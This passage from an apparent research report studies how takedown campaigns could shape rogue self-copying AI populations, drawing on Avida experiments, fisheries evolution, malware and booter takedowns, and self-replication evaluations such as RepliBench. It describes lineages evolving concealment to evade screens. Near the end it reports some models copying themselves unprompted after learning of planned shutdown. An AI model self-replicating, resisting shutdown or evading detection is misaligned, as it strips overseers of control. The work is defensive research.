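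This concealment barely slowed copying, unlike the kind in the earlier model. Ofria's programs lost only the time they spent inactive in the test, and outside it they could copy as fast as their other instructions allowed. The screen was meant to keep copying slow, but it favoured programs that were both fast and concealed.

The second round shows why an imperfect screen can fail even when programs cannot detect the test. The system tested a program only when it carried a new mutation, so a fast program that passed once could produce many unmutated descendants without another test. A lineage that passed half its tests risked failure only when it mutated, and kept the benefit of fast copying in between. A filter that checks software only at installation has the same weakness. Repeated checks would soon catch most such programs. If the checks were independent, a program that copied slowly in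 half of them would have about one chance in a thousand of passing ten in a row.

This is a recollection of an experiment designed for another purpose, not a controlled study of removal. A controlled study would compare many populations with and without the screen, starting from the same ancestors, and report how often evasion evolved and how long it took. The story is good evidence that selection can produce this kind of concealment in very simple programs. It does not show how likely the same outcome would be in a takedown campaign, where copies might mutate far less often or defenders might use many different tests.

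### When slower copiers win

A better-controlled Avida experiment shows that the fastest copier does not always win, although the experiment varied the mutation rate and not the rate at which the researchers removed programs. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*, Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) let each of 40 ancestral programs evolve in two populations that were identical except that one had four times the mutation rate of the other.

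In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then made the two programs in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, the slower copier won once the mutation rate was high enough, because mutations did less damage to its offspring.

The reason is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Let U be the average number of mutations in each new copy, and suppose a fast program makes 1.5 copies in the time a slow one makes 1. If 80 per cent of mutations ruin a fast program but only 40 per cent ruin a slow one, the numbers of working offspring are

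1.5e^(−0.8U) and e^(−0.4U)

At U = 0.5 these are 1.01 for the fast program and 0.82 for the slow one, so the fast program wins. At U = 2 they are 0.30 and 0.45, so the slow program wins. The two values are equal at about U = 1.01.

Harmful mutations here remove some copies as soon as they start, and they remove a larger share of one type than of the other. A takedown could have a similar effect if fast copying produced badly configured installations that defenders could easily block. Mutation itself would matter mainly for agents that rewrote their own instructions and sometimes broke them.

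Researchers could also use Avida to test the dispute over uniform removal directly. In a common set-up, space is limited, and once it is full, each new program overwrites an existing one. Crowding then endangers established programs of any age, which is close to the case in which extra random deaths should not change the pace of copying that selection favours. If researchers instead let new programs start only in empty spaces, crowding would harm newcomers and the Williams pattern should appear.

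The theory of uniform removal, with its made-up fast and slow copies, gives two predictions for such an experiment. Under the overwriting rule, the fast type should win at every removal rate it can survive. Under the empty-space rule, the slow type should win until removal passes 70 per cent a week. An experiment could test both predictions by varying the removal rate and the rule for placing offspring, and it could run for far more generations than any experiment on flies.

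### Control and its limits

When researchers set each population's death rate themselves, they can be much more confident that it caused the change. The fly researchers varied mortality but kept density constant, and the nematode experiment also separated the number of deaths from their cause. Observers of a takedown campaign could rarely separate these factors, because a campaign that removed more copies would probably also use different methods to find them.

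These experiments also raised mortality, as a takedown campaign would, whereas the main guppy transplants lowered it. A population may not adapt to rising danger as readily as to falling danger.

But by holding density constant, researchers remove feedback that could be important. In a real outbreak, takedowns would reduce the number of copies, leave more devices free and perhaps lead defenders to relax, and each of these changes could alter selection again. The fly experiments therefore show how a population responds to a lasting death rate under one form of crowding, but not how the form of crowding would change during a campaign.

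Experiments on small laboratory populations may also underestimate what a large rogue population could evolve, particularly if the useful variants are rare at the start. In the earlier example of a million rogue copies, one in a thousand copied slowly enough to survive a sudden rise in takedowns. A random sample of 500 from that population would have about a 61 per cent chance of containing no slow copiers, and the same rise in takedowns might then wipe it out. Small populations also lose rare variants by chance from one generation to the next.

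Laboratory populations are also usually closed. Flies and worms cannot pass a successful trait to unrelated neighbours or be restored from a backup after they die, but rogue copies might be able to do both. Restoring backups would slow evolution by bringing back earlier versions, while sharing useful instructions could spread a new trait faster than any lineage could grow.

The researchers mostly set their rules for killing in advance, while real defenders would change their methods when a campaign stopped working. Ofria came closest to doing that, since he changed his screen twice after copying rates rose again.

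## Observations of fished populations

Fishing crews caught northern cod off Labrador and Newfoundland for centuries before the population collapsed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Fishing resembles a takedown campaign more than a laboratory cull does, because people remove wild animals for decades and can change their methods when the animals become scarce. Biologists have studied how fishing affects the age at which fish mature and how hard the survivors are to catch.

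### Earlier maturity in northern cod

The age at which half of female northern cod were mature fell from about six years in the mid-1980s to about five by the mid-1990s. As with the guppies, extra food for the survivors could have caused this without evolution.

Olsen, Heino and colleagues (2004), in *Maturation trends indicative of rapid evolution preceded the collapse of northern cod*, tested that explanation with survey records of 10,778 females. They estimated the chance that an immature fish of a given age and length would soon mature. Extra food would make a fish grow faster, but should not change its chance of maturing at a given age and length. That chance still rose, and a female that grew at the average rate reached a 50% chance of maturing at about age six if she was born in 1980, but at about age five if she was born in 1987. The cod were also growing slowly during the collapse,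 which would normally have delayed maturity.

Olsen and colleagues take this as strong evidence that fishing favoured cod with an inherited tendency to mature early. Crews caught immature cod as well as adults, so a fish that matured late was more likely to die before it bred. The researchers could not rule out that cod with different genes had moved in from elsewhere, or that maturity also depended on something other than growth, such as the presence of other adults.

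Earlier maturity did not save the population, which was still at a historic low a decade after Canada closed the fishery in 1992. A rogue AI population could likewise evolve faster copying under heavy takedowns and keep shrinking.

The change was visible well before the closure. When Olsen and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the data available in 1985, they found a shift in one of the three survey areas with more than 95 per cent confidence. Defenders who wanted a similar warning would have to record how soon each copy spread, as well as how many copies they removed.

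### Removing the largest fish

In 2002, the biologists David Conover and Stephan Munch reported an experiment on Atlantic silversides, a small marine fish. They removed 90 per cent of each generation. As Scientific American's *Study Questions Wisdom of Harvesting Only the Largest Fish* describes, they took the largest fish from some tanks, the smallest from others and a random sample from the rest, then bred from the survivors. At first, taking the largest fish gave the heaviest catches. After four generations, the tanks that lost their smallest fish yielded twice the total weight of those that lost their largest, and their average fish was twice as heavy.

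Every tank had lost the same share of its fish, so the difference came from which fish the researchers removed. The tanks differed in growth, not in age at breeding. Salinas, Perez and colleagues (2012), in *The response of correlated traits following cessation of fishery-induced selection*, explain that the researchers measured the fish at 190 days and let only the chosen tenth spawn. A silverside therefore could not breed before the cull. Where the researchers took the largest fish, it could survive only by staying small. Wild cod can also breed before they are big enough to be worth catching.

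According to the Mail & Guardian, the fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn objected that the experiment had shown only that growth rates are heritable. His criticism is fair when the experiment is used to set fishing rules, since few real fisheries remove nine fish in ten strictly by size. It matters less for this report, because the experiment shows that two campaigns with equal removal rates can have opposite effects.

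A similar experiment on zebrafish did measure age at maturity. In *Fisheries-induced life-history changes recover in experimentally harvested fish populations*, Van Dijk, Sadler and colleagues (2024) describe lines that lost 75 per cent of their fish in each of five generations. Fish from lines that had lost their largest members matured 15 days earlier than fish from lines that had lost their smallest, and put more of their energy into reproduction. But lines harvested at random matured about as early as those that had lost their largest fish, so compared with random removal, taking the small fish had delayed maturity and taking the large fish had not brought it forward.

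### The search for genetic change

Geneticists have looked for more direct evidence of evolution by comparing the DNA of fish caught decades apart. Han, Brennan and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic evidence for fisheries-induced evolution in Eastern Baltic cod*, studied a population that crews had typically fished at two to three times the sustainable rate. They worked out the ages of 154 cod from chemical layers in their ear stones, and found that the length at which growth levels off had fallen by 48 per cent between 1996 and 2019. Over the same period, the 336 genetic variants most closely associated with growth had changed in frequency in a consistent direction, far more so than random sets of variants.

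The Baltic also became warmer and lost oxygen during those years. Han and colleagues calculate that the warming should have shrunk the cod by only about 6 per cent. They add that a lack of oxygen should have slowed growth at every age, but the cod grew as much in their first year as before. The environment therefore probably doesn't explain the whole decline, though it could still explain much of it. *Harvest‐induced evolution and effective population size* describes a computer model of cod in which evolution under heavy fishing reduced final length by about 7 centimetres, compared with an observed decline of some 60 centimetres in the Baltic. The simulated cod matured earlier even when the researchers switched evolution off, because there was less competition for food.

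Han and colleagues do not claim to prove that fishing caused the genetic changes. No single variant was linked to growth strongly enough to pass a strict statistical test. There are also no reliable records of the population's age at maturity, so the study cannot show whether the cod now breed earlier.

Earlier genetic work had found little sign of evolution. In *Genomic stability through time despite decades of exploitation in cod*, Pinsky and colleagues (2021) found no strong selective sweeps in cod from either side of the Atlantic. In such a sweep, a useful variant spreads quickly through a population and carries the neighbouring DNA with it. They could not exclude small changes in many genes, and *Detecting parallel polygenic adaptation to novel evolutionary pressure in wild populations* later reported such changes occurring in parallel in northeast and northwest Atlantic cod over seven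 to ten decades.

Selection is not the only possible cause of such changes. *A century of anthropogenic perturbations impact genomic signatures* (Helmerson, Durant and colleagues, 2025) found that migratory cod in the Barents Sea had interbred with coastal cod, especially in recent decades. Interbreeding can change gene frequencies without selection, but it would be a less obvious explanation for parallel changes on both sides of an ocean. The cause is also uncertain in *Recent Polygenic Adaptation in Heavily Fished Malawi Cichlids*, a study of fish that now mature at a much smaller size than they did fifty years ago. It found signs of selection at hundreds of places in the genome, but some of them may reflect much older adaptation to a shallow, cloudy lake rather than to fishing.

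Evolution may be easier to find in software than it has been in cod. Cod seem to change through many genes with small effects, whereas one edited instruction could double the rate at which an AI copies itself. Defenders who kept samples of the copies they removed might find such an edit easily.

### Bold fish and the gear that catches them

In 1975, researchers at the University of Illinois began to record every largemouth bass that anglers caught in Ridge Lake. *Largemouth bass vulnerability to being caught by anglers a heritable trait* (2009) describes how anglers reserved fishing times and kept each fish alive until it could be tagged and released. Some bass were caught up to 16 times in a year. Yet when the researchers drained the lake, about 200 of the roughly 1,700 bass had never been caught, according to Scientific American.

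David Philipp and his colleagues then bred separate lines from the bass that were easy to catch and those that were hard to catch. Three generations of breeding showed that the tendency was heritable, as they reported in *Selection for Vulnerability to Angling in Largemouth Bass* (2009). The inheritance was weak, since only about 15 per cent of the difference between the chosen parents and the average bass reappeared in the offspring. Because the anglers had released their catch and the researchers chose the parents, the experiment shows only that angling could make bass harder to catch, not that it has done so in other lakes. Nautilus' *How fishing could change the evolution of fish* calls the extent of such changes in the wild a mystery.

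Many fish seem to get caught because they are bold, or willing to take risks. Robert Arlinghaus and colleagues concluded this in a 2017 review of angling, according to *Behavioural responses to human‐induced change*. They expected heavily fished populations to develop a "timidity syndrome" as the bold fish disappeared. However, fish learn some of this caution. A carp that avoids hooks after one painful experience has not evolved, so its offspring may be as easy to catch as it once was.

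The effect also depends on the gear. *Personality in juvenile Atlantic cod ecotypes and implications for fisheries management* lists the kinds of fish that each method tends to catch.

| Gear | How it works | Fish it tends to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Rods and longlines | A fish takes a baited hook | Bold and active |
| Pots and traps | A fish swims in and cannot get out | Bold and exploratory |
| Gill nets | A fish swims into a hanging mesh | Bold and active |
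| Seines | A crew draws a net around the fish | Shy |
| Trawls | A boat tows a net through the water | Shy, active and sociable |

Hooks, traps and gill nets are passive gear, which catches only the fish that come to it. Seines and trawls take what is in their path, but they also catch some fish more readily than others. If they mostly catch shy fish, they should favour bold ones, the reverse of what hooks do. *Personality in juvenile Atlantic cod ecotypes and implications for fisheries management* therefore suggests mixing methods so that together they favour neither bold nor shy fish.

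A decoy computer that detects rogue copies when they attack it would work like a baited hook, and would favour copies that look for hosts rarely or carefully. A scan of every device on a network would be more like a trawl. It would also reach these quieter copies, so slowing down would offer little protection. Using both methods might reduce the advantage of being quiet without making the more active copies any safer.

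Bold fish are not always more active. *Consistent Selection towards Low Activity Phenotypes When Catchability Depends on Encounters* notes that active carp, trout and cod are easier to catch with passive gear, but that of two lines of bass, the more easily caught was no more active. Aggression seems to matter more in bass. A defender could similarly assume that an alarm detects fast copying when it actually detects one clumsy method of breaking in.

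Models also differ on how often fishing would produce timid fish. *Evolutionary effects of fishing gear on foraging behavior and life‐history traits* predicts less boldness under a wide range of conditions when the gear attracts fish that are looking for food. An earlier model by Andersen and colleagues predicted this only when crews took just the large fish and caught bold ones much more readily than shy ones. The outcome is hard to predict partly because a higher death rate can itself favour boldness, since a fish that will probably die soon gains little from caution. Hooks can therefore have two opposite effects, and fish become timid only if the extra danger to bold fish is large enough.

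Timid fish do not necessarily grow much more slowly. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of vulnerability to hook‐and‐line fishing* studied ponds of carp that had never been exposed to hooks. It found that angling selected against boldness far more strongly than against fast growth, and that the two traits were only modestly linked. But timidity can have other drawbacks. Male bass guard their nests, and Science News' *Among bass, easiest to catch are best dads* reports that the males that are easiest to catch are also the best guards.

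Alos and colleagues (2015) warn that survivors that avoid gear can also distort estimates of how many fish are left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lake holds 500 bold fish and 500 timid ones, and that anglers remove 10 per cent of the bold and 1 per cent of the timid each week. They catch 55 fish in the first week. After twenty weeks they catch about 10 a week, a fall of 82 per cent, but about 470 of the 1,000 fish remain. A security team that judged a rogue AI population by weekly detections could likewise overestimate how much it had reduced that population.

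### When the fishing stops

After five generations, Conover and his colleagues stopped choosing silversides by size and removed them at random from every tank. The fish that had evolved to be small were about 12 millimetres shorter than the controls when random removal began and 6 millimetres shorter when it ended, as van Dijk and colleagues report. Removals had continued, so ending the targeting of the largest fish was enough for this partial recovery. At the same rate, a full recovery would take about 12 generations, or some 60 years for cod, according to *'Undesirable' evolution can be reversed in fish, scientists show* (2009).

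Other traits recovered unevenly. Salinas and colleagues found that larval survival had returned to normal and egg size had partly recovered, but the number of vertebrae and feeding rate had not recovered. They suggest that traits closely tied to breeding and early survival recover sooner because natural selection acts on them more strongly.

After ten generations without harvesting, the zebrafish line that had lost its largest fish and the line that had lost its smallest no longer differed in length. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that such changes are reversible given enough time, but the control fish were still 6.4 per cent longer than those in either line.

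In northern cod, the trend towards earlier maturity stopped within about two years of the closure and may have begun to reverse. *Assessing changes in age and size at maturation in collapsing populations* reports the same pattern in a wider study of collapsed cod stocks. Eastern Baltic cod have not recovered since targeted fishing was banned in 2019, but too little time has passed to tell whether evolution is holding them back. In the cod simulation, the total weight of fish recovered quickly once fishing stopped, but the inherited traits took much longer.

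If rogue copies produced a new generation every four days, 12 generations would take 48 days. Their numbers might still recover before their traits did, so defenders running a second campaign could face a population as large as the original and harder to detect. The traits would revert only if the old ones had an advantage. Large fish lay more eggs, which probably helped the small silversides and zebrafish to recover. Fast copies would similarly outcompete quiet ones after defenders relaxed, but a disguise with no drawbacks could persist indefinitely.

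### Size and activity in software

Size-selective fishing has no close counterpart among rogue copies. A copy on a powerful server might run faster and attract more attention than one on a TV box, but its offspring would start on whatever machines they could find. Removing the copies on servers would then have little effect on what the next generation inherited, unless some lineages sought out servers more than others. Nets that take large fish also take older ones, because fish grow as they age, but defenders could target busy copies regardless of age.

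Activity is a better comparison, because a fish has to search for food and a copy has to search for hosts. But caution slows a carp's growth only a little, while it would directly slow a copy's spread, so decoys and alarms might slow copying more than hooks slow fish growth.

Fishing crews tend to stop when the catch no longer covers the cost of the trip, and they want fish to be there the following year. Defenders might also stop when removing more copies no longer seems worth the expense, which would leave the copies that are hardest to find. But they could instead decide to spend far more to remove the last copy than they spent on the first.

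## Records of malware and cybercrime takedowns

Malware is closer to a rogue AI population than fish are, because it is software that runs on other people's machines without permission, and its operators can rent new servers. Defenders have been trying to remove it for decades. Much of it belongs to botnets, which are networks of infected machines (bots) that criminals direct through control servers. Police and security companies have attacked botnets and other online criminal services often enough for researchers to measure the effects.

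One serious weakness of the comparison is that people redesign malware. When a botnet comes back from a takedown with new features, a programmer probably planned them, so the change is not good evidence of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich also cited this kind of foresight as their reason for doubting that selection would shape capable AI agents. Malware may therefore be a better guide than fish to rogue copies that can plan, but a worse guide to copies that change only by accident.

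### Code Red and Slammer

Two old worms (programs that spread between machines without a user's help) show how fast software can copy itself. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) report in *Code-Red* that Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. Its doubling time was 37 minutes, according to a news report in the SecLists archive. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that Slammer, released in January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes.

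Starting from one machine, Code Red would have needed 18 or 19 doublings, or about 11 hours, to reach its full number of infected machines. Slammer would have needed about 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes, to reach its total of some 75,000. Slammer could spread so quickly partly because it was only 376 bytes long, compared with about 4,000 for Code Red. A one-gigabyte AI model would be over two and a half million times the size of Slammer, so a rogue copy that carried its own model could not spread nearly as fast.

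Slammer was very easy to detect. At its peak, the infected machines sent about 55 million probes a second. The internet then had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so if the probes were spread evenly, each address would have received one roughly every 78 seconds. Anyone monitoring a few unused addresses could have noticed the outbreak almost at once. But this did Slammer little harm because, as *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) concludes, it spread too fast for any human response.

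Slammer also ran out of hosts. Once it had infected 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, nine in ten probes that reached a vulnerable machine reached one that was already infected, so growth slowed. From then on, a lineage could persist only by staying on machines it had already infected, and fast copying was of little further use.

Slammer spread about 260 times as fast as Code Red, but neither worm's speed was a response to takedowns. Slammer was a separate program with a different design, so the comparison does not show a lineage getting faster.

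### Emotet and Qakbot

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details. It grew into a botnet whose operators sold access to infected machines, often to gangs that spread ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes how authorities in eight countries took control of its several hundred servers in January 2021 and made the infected machines connect to police servers instead. The program stayed on those machines until 25 April, when an operation led by German police removed it, according to NetSec.news.

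Emotet returned on 14 November 2021, nine and a half months after its takedown. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* describes how its operators got their first new machines through another botnet, TrickBot, so Emotet did not regrow from bots that the police had missed. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who thought the operators of the Conti ransomware group had greatly influenced the decision to revive it. The two arrests and the loss of every server had evidently left enough people and code to start again.

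The new Emotet botnet was smaller than the original. *Emotet Redux* (2022), a report by the telecoms company Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, counted about 130,000 bots between November 2021 and early March 2022. Emotet had previously infected more than 1.6 million devices, though probably over a longer period. New bots did not appear in large numbers until mid-January 2022, almost a year after the takedown. The daily count fell sharply after 4 March, to 2,855 bots, but had risen again to 6,435 by the time the report was published on 8 March.

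Emotet had changed little in other ways. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Emotet Returns* found that the traffic from an infected machine looked much as it had before the takedown, except that the bot now encrypted its messages to the control servers. Black Lotus Labs also noticed that the new botnet was simpler. Up to 80 per cent of the old botnet's control servers had been infected machines that relayed orders to other bots, but the new one had no such relays. The team could not tell whether Emotet's operators had abandoned them or had not yet rebuilt them.

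The control servers had been active for 29 days on average, compared with 38 days in 2019. But the new botnet was less than four months old, so none of its servers could have lasted longer than that, and many had only just started. Black Lotus Labs expected that the average might change as the botnet became established. Here again, a shorter average does not necessarily mean that anything about the software has changed.

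Qakbot, which criminals had run since 2007, returned sooner. On 29 August 2023, the US government announced that it and its partners had seized Qakbot's control servers and removed the program from tens of thousands of machines, as Krebs on Security (2023) reported. The authorities had identified more than 700,000 infected computers, according to Sophos' *Qakbot campaign delivered Black Basta ransomware*. By 11 December, Microsoft was tracking a new Qakbot campaign. Vumetric's *Qakbot's backbot* (2023) says the campaign's volume was low and that researchers at the security company Proofpoint found only "minor tweaks" in the program.

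The FBI's takedown of Qakbot destroyed bots but not the means of making new ones. Researchers at the security group Cisco Talos found that an email campaign by the criminals behind Qakbot had begun in early August and continued through the takedown. They concluded that the operation had disabled the control servers but not the system for sending infected emails, according to ITPro's *Qakbot threat still lingering despite FBI takedown*. A rogue AI copy would be both the bot and the means of making more, so removing every running copy would end the outbreak unless something restarted it.

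Removing one malware family may also help its rivals. Shadowserver's *Qakbot Botnet Disruption* warns that the police uninstalled only Qakbot, so other malware was probably still running on many of the same machines. Among rogue copies, a takedown of one recognisable lineage could likewise leave its machines to another that defenders could not yet recognise. The copies running on those machines might then be harder to detect, even if no lineage had changed.

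After the takedowns, Emotet and Qakbot mostly resumed what they had been doing, on a smaller scale. Emotet's encryption may have made it slightly harder to inspect, but there is no sign in either case that the takedown favoured faster spread.

### Booters seized in waves

The best measurements come from takedowns of booters, websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. For a few dollars, a customer can flood someone else's connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Booters are small businesses, not programs that copy themselves. But police have seized them in several waves, and researchers already knew which ones existed, so they could follow the whole group. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, studied the two takedowns of 2018, and Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied the next two.

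| Date | What police seized | Fall in attacks worldwide | How long the fall lasted | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Webstresser, the largest booter | 21% | 3 weeks | New booters within a couple of weeks |
| December 2018 | 15 web addresses, which closed 7 working booters | 32% | 10 weeks | One seized booter in March 2019, under a similar name |
| December 2022 | 49 addresses belonging to 48 booters | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | 25 of the 48, half of those within 19 hours |
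| May 2023 | 13 addresses belonging to 11 booters | No clear fall | – | All 11, half of them within 42 hours |

The fall in attacks after December 2022 is well supported, because it appears in four separate data sets: two networks of decoy machines, alerts from a security company's customers, and the totals that booters report themselves. Its cause is less certain. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four data sets show a significant decline at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the measured fall as an upper limit on the seizures' effect.

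After the first of the two later waves, the typical returning booter was offline for 19 hours in total and had a working site 8 hours after registering a new address. After the second wave, the typical returning booter was offline for 42 hours but had a working site only 2 hours after registration. Operators apparently waited longer before buying a new address. Vu and colleagues suggest that operators were better prepared the second time, although there were too few cases for a reliable statistical test. Some operators had prepared before any seizure. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) describes one booter in the December 2018 wave that already had an unused replacement address. Three days after the takedown, it was among the million most popular sites on the web.

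The strongest sign of selection is the rise in the share of booters that returned, from 52 per cent after the first wave to 100 per cent after the second. Nine of the 11 booters in the second wave had already been seized in the first and come back. If each had still had a 52 per cent chance of returning, all nine would have done so only about three times in a thousand. The first wave had probably removed the least committed operators, leaving a more persistent group for the second. Vu and colleagues similarly suggest that takedowns may drive out only people who were weakly involved to begin with. The operators may also have learned from the first seizure, and it isn't possible to separate the two explanations with these numbers.

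Tougher booters were more likely to survive removal, just as tougher nematodes were more likely to survive heat. Removal did not favor booters that multiplied faster, since a single operator with one website had practically no offspring. A takedown of rogue copies might have the same effect if some lineages could restart from backups and others could not. The next takedown would then achieve less, even if no lineage had begun to copy faster or hide better.

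Booters could not easily hide, because their customers had to find them. Of the 25 addresses that Vu and colleagues traced after the first wave, 19 closely resembled the old ones. Even so, the replacement sites together attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the originals. A booter that hid more thoroughly would presumably have lost still more business. Rogue copies would not need customers unless they sold something, so they might lose much less by hiding.

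Two waves of takedowns left the booter market with different structures. After the wave of December 2018, in which police closed two of the three largest booters, the third went on to hold about 60 per cent of the market. After the wave of December 2022, attacks recovered because many small booters opened, none of which gained a large share. Police used much the same method both times, so it would be hard to predict from the method alone whether a takedown would leave one large booter or many small ones.

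The attacks may have become harder to measure. From March 2019, the attack totals that booters published rose again, while the number of attacks recorded by decoy machines stayed roughly flat. Collier and colleagues believe booters were switching to a type of attack that those decoys do not record. Takedowns may not have caused the switch, because many websites had also bought protection against the older type. Anyone who relied only on the decoys would have thought the takedown was still working.

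Police are still seizing booters. They took down 27 in December 2024, according to Vu and colleagues, and headlines collected by the security company Aviatrix report that in April 2026 they seized 53 web addresses and emailed 75,000 users. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), from the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that such campaigns could succeed without eliminating the market if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and became niche services for committed criminals. On this view, it is acceptable for the surviving booters to be hardier as long as there are far fewer of them.

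### When many copies depend on one server

The two stages of the Emotet operation removed copies in different ways. In January, the police seized the servers that all the machines depended on, which stopped every bot from receiving orders at the same time, regardless of how well hidden it was or how quickly it spread. In April, they deleted the program from individual machines. Seizing a server affects all the copies that share it equally, so it cannot select among them, although it can select between groups that use different servers.

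This kind of dependence can be hard to see from outside. When police closed Webstresser, several smaller booters also disappeared, apparently because they had been reselling its attacks under their own names. Vu and colleagues found a similar concentration after the later waves, when seized sites kept receiving automated orders from other software. Ten booters accounted for 97 per cent of that traffic. Counting websites would therefore have overstated the number of independent targets.

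Shared dependence changes what selection favours, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a rogue lineage grows by 20 per cent a week before removals, and defenders remove a random tenth of its copies every week, it still grows by 8 per cent a week. Suppose instead that every copy relies on one server, which defenders have a 10 per cent chance of seizing each week. Average growth across many such lineages is still 8 per cent a week, but each one has only about a 12 per cent chance of lasting 20 weeks.

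Suppose another lineage divides its copies among ten servers, each with the same risk, and replaces any it loses. It would almost never lose all ten in a week. Even if running the extra servers cut its growth to 14 per cent a week before removals, it would still grow by about 2.6 per cent a week after removals, and would very probably outlast the lineage with one server. Removing many copies at once therefore favours lineages that spread their copies across servers. Spreading copies is a different trait from fast copying or concealment, and in this example it slows copying.

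Seizing a server can also leave the copies on infected machines running. Vu and colleagues note that millions of machines still carried the Conficker worm years after defenders had diverted its communications to their own servers, and that many routers still had the VPNFilter malware two years after a similar operation. Such machines may no longer be under a criminal's control, but nobody has cleaned them. Someone tallying takedowns could count the copies on them as either removed or surviving.

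For rogue AI, the effect of a takedown would depend on what the copies shared. If they all sent their requests to a model on one rented server, seizing that server would stop them all. If each ran its own model but had downloaded it from the same public site, deleting the file there would prevent some new copies from starting but, unlike most removals, would not stop existing ones. A lineage would then persist mainly through copies that lasted a long time or could pass the model directly to a new host.

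In October 2016, HackForums, a large online forum, closed the section where booters advertised. No booter lost its servers, but customers found it harder to choose one. Attacks fell by about 30 per cent and stayed low for 13 weeks, longer than after any of the seizures that Collier and colleagues studied. Defenders might likewise do more damage to a rogue population by removing something that new copies need than by hunting existing ones.

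### Families missing from the record

Emotet and Qakbot are famous partly because they returned. A botnet that stayed down after a takedown would attract fewer reports, so well-known cases will make malware look more resilient than it is. Vu and colleagues also mention LockBit, a ransomware group that reappeared a week after a large police operation in 2024. Such cases show that fast recovery is possible, but not how common it is.

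The booter study avoids much of this problem because it followed every service that police had seized. Half of the services that returned after the first wave were back within 19 hours, but they made up only about a quarter of all 48, because 23 never returned. A researcher who had started from a list of active booters would have missed those 23.

Even this study could have missed some survivors. Vu and colleagues traced returning booters mainly through announcements on their Telegram channels. An operator who restarted under a new name and on a new channel without announcing it would seem to have quit, and the new site would look like one of the small newcomers. The 23 booters that the study counts as gone may therefore include the best-hidden survivors.

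But some of the 23 might have closed anyway. Several booters left the market voluntarily in the weeks before the first wave. Police also tend to choose targets when they are unusually large, and such targets are likely to shrink later. Part of the decline after a takedown, including the difference between the old and new Emotet, may therefore have other causes.

Undiscovered malware poses a harder problem, particularly for claims about concealment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 80 conspicuous families and 20 hidden ones, and that researchers find 90 per cent of the conspicuous families and 10 per cent of the hidden ones. They would know of 72 conspicuous families and 2 hidden ones, so 3 per cent of known families would be hidden. If takedowns then wiped out half the conspicuous families and no hidden ones, the true share of hidden families would rise from 20 to 33 per cent,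 but their share of known families would rise only from 3 to 5 per cent.

The lack of any clear trend towards concealment in these cases is therefore weak evidence that no such trend exists. To find one, defenders would need a count that did not depend on the alarms they used for removals, such as one made by thoroughly inspecting devices picked at random.

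## Tests and arguments about self-copying AI systems

Emotet and Qakbot came back because people rebuilt them. A rogue AI population would have to find machines and start new copies without such help. Several groups have tested whether AI systems can do parts of this and have produced the first measured rates of copying, but none has measured how takedowns would change those rates.

### Copying to a machine that is already open

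In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran one of the simplest tests. They gave each of 32 language models the software to run commands and told the model to replicate itself, but did not explain how. A trial succeeded if a separate copy was running and answering requests at the end. The system already had access to the target device, and the test took place on the researchers' own server in containers, which are isolated environments that behave like separate computers.

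Eleven of the 32 systems managed this at least once in ten trials. The success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. These figures are rough because each system had only ten trials. In further trials, some systems copied themselves without being told to, after discovering during another task that people intended to shut them down.

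The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more of the steps that a rogue copy would need. The institute, a government body, tests AI models on RepliBench, a set of tasks that includes obtaining a model's weights, buying computing time, starting a copy and keeping access to the machine it runs on. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

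The best AI models did well at obtaining money and computing time, but struggled to start copies and to keep access afterwards. If rogue copies often lost their machines because they couldn't keep access, the losses would add to the background death rate, which makes a population easier to eradicate in the earlier models of visible copying.

RepliBench tasks are simplified, and a system making a real copy of itself would have to complete several of them in a row without anyone noticing. If the steps were independent, a system that passed each of four steps 60 per cent of the time would complete all four in 13 per cent of attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try. The institute had seen no evidence of models spontaneously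 trying to copy themselves.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a system gets. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier RepliBench result for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 15 of 20 task families, the model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A system that failed 93 per cent of its attempts at a task would meet that standard. This is a fair measure for a copy that can keep trying, but the chance of success in a single attempt would matter more if the first failure set off an alarm.

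### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues, who work with Palisade Research, combined hacking and copying in one test. A model had to break into a web server, find login details there, copy a model to the server and get the copy to answer requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | What it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 9 (19%) |
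| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
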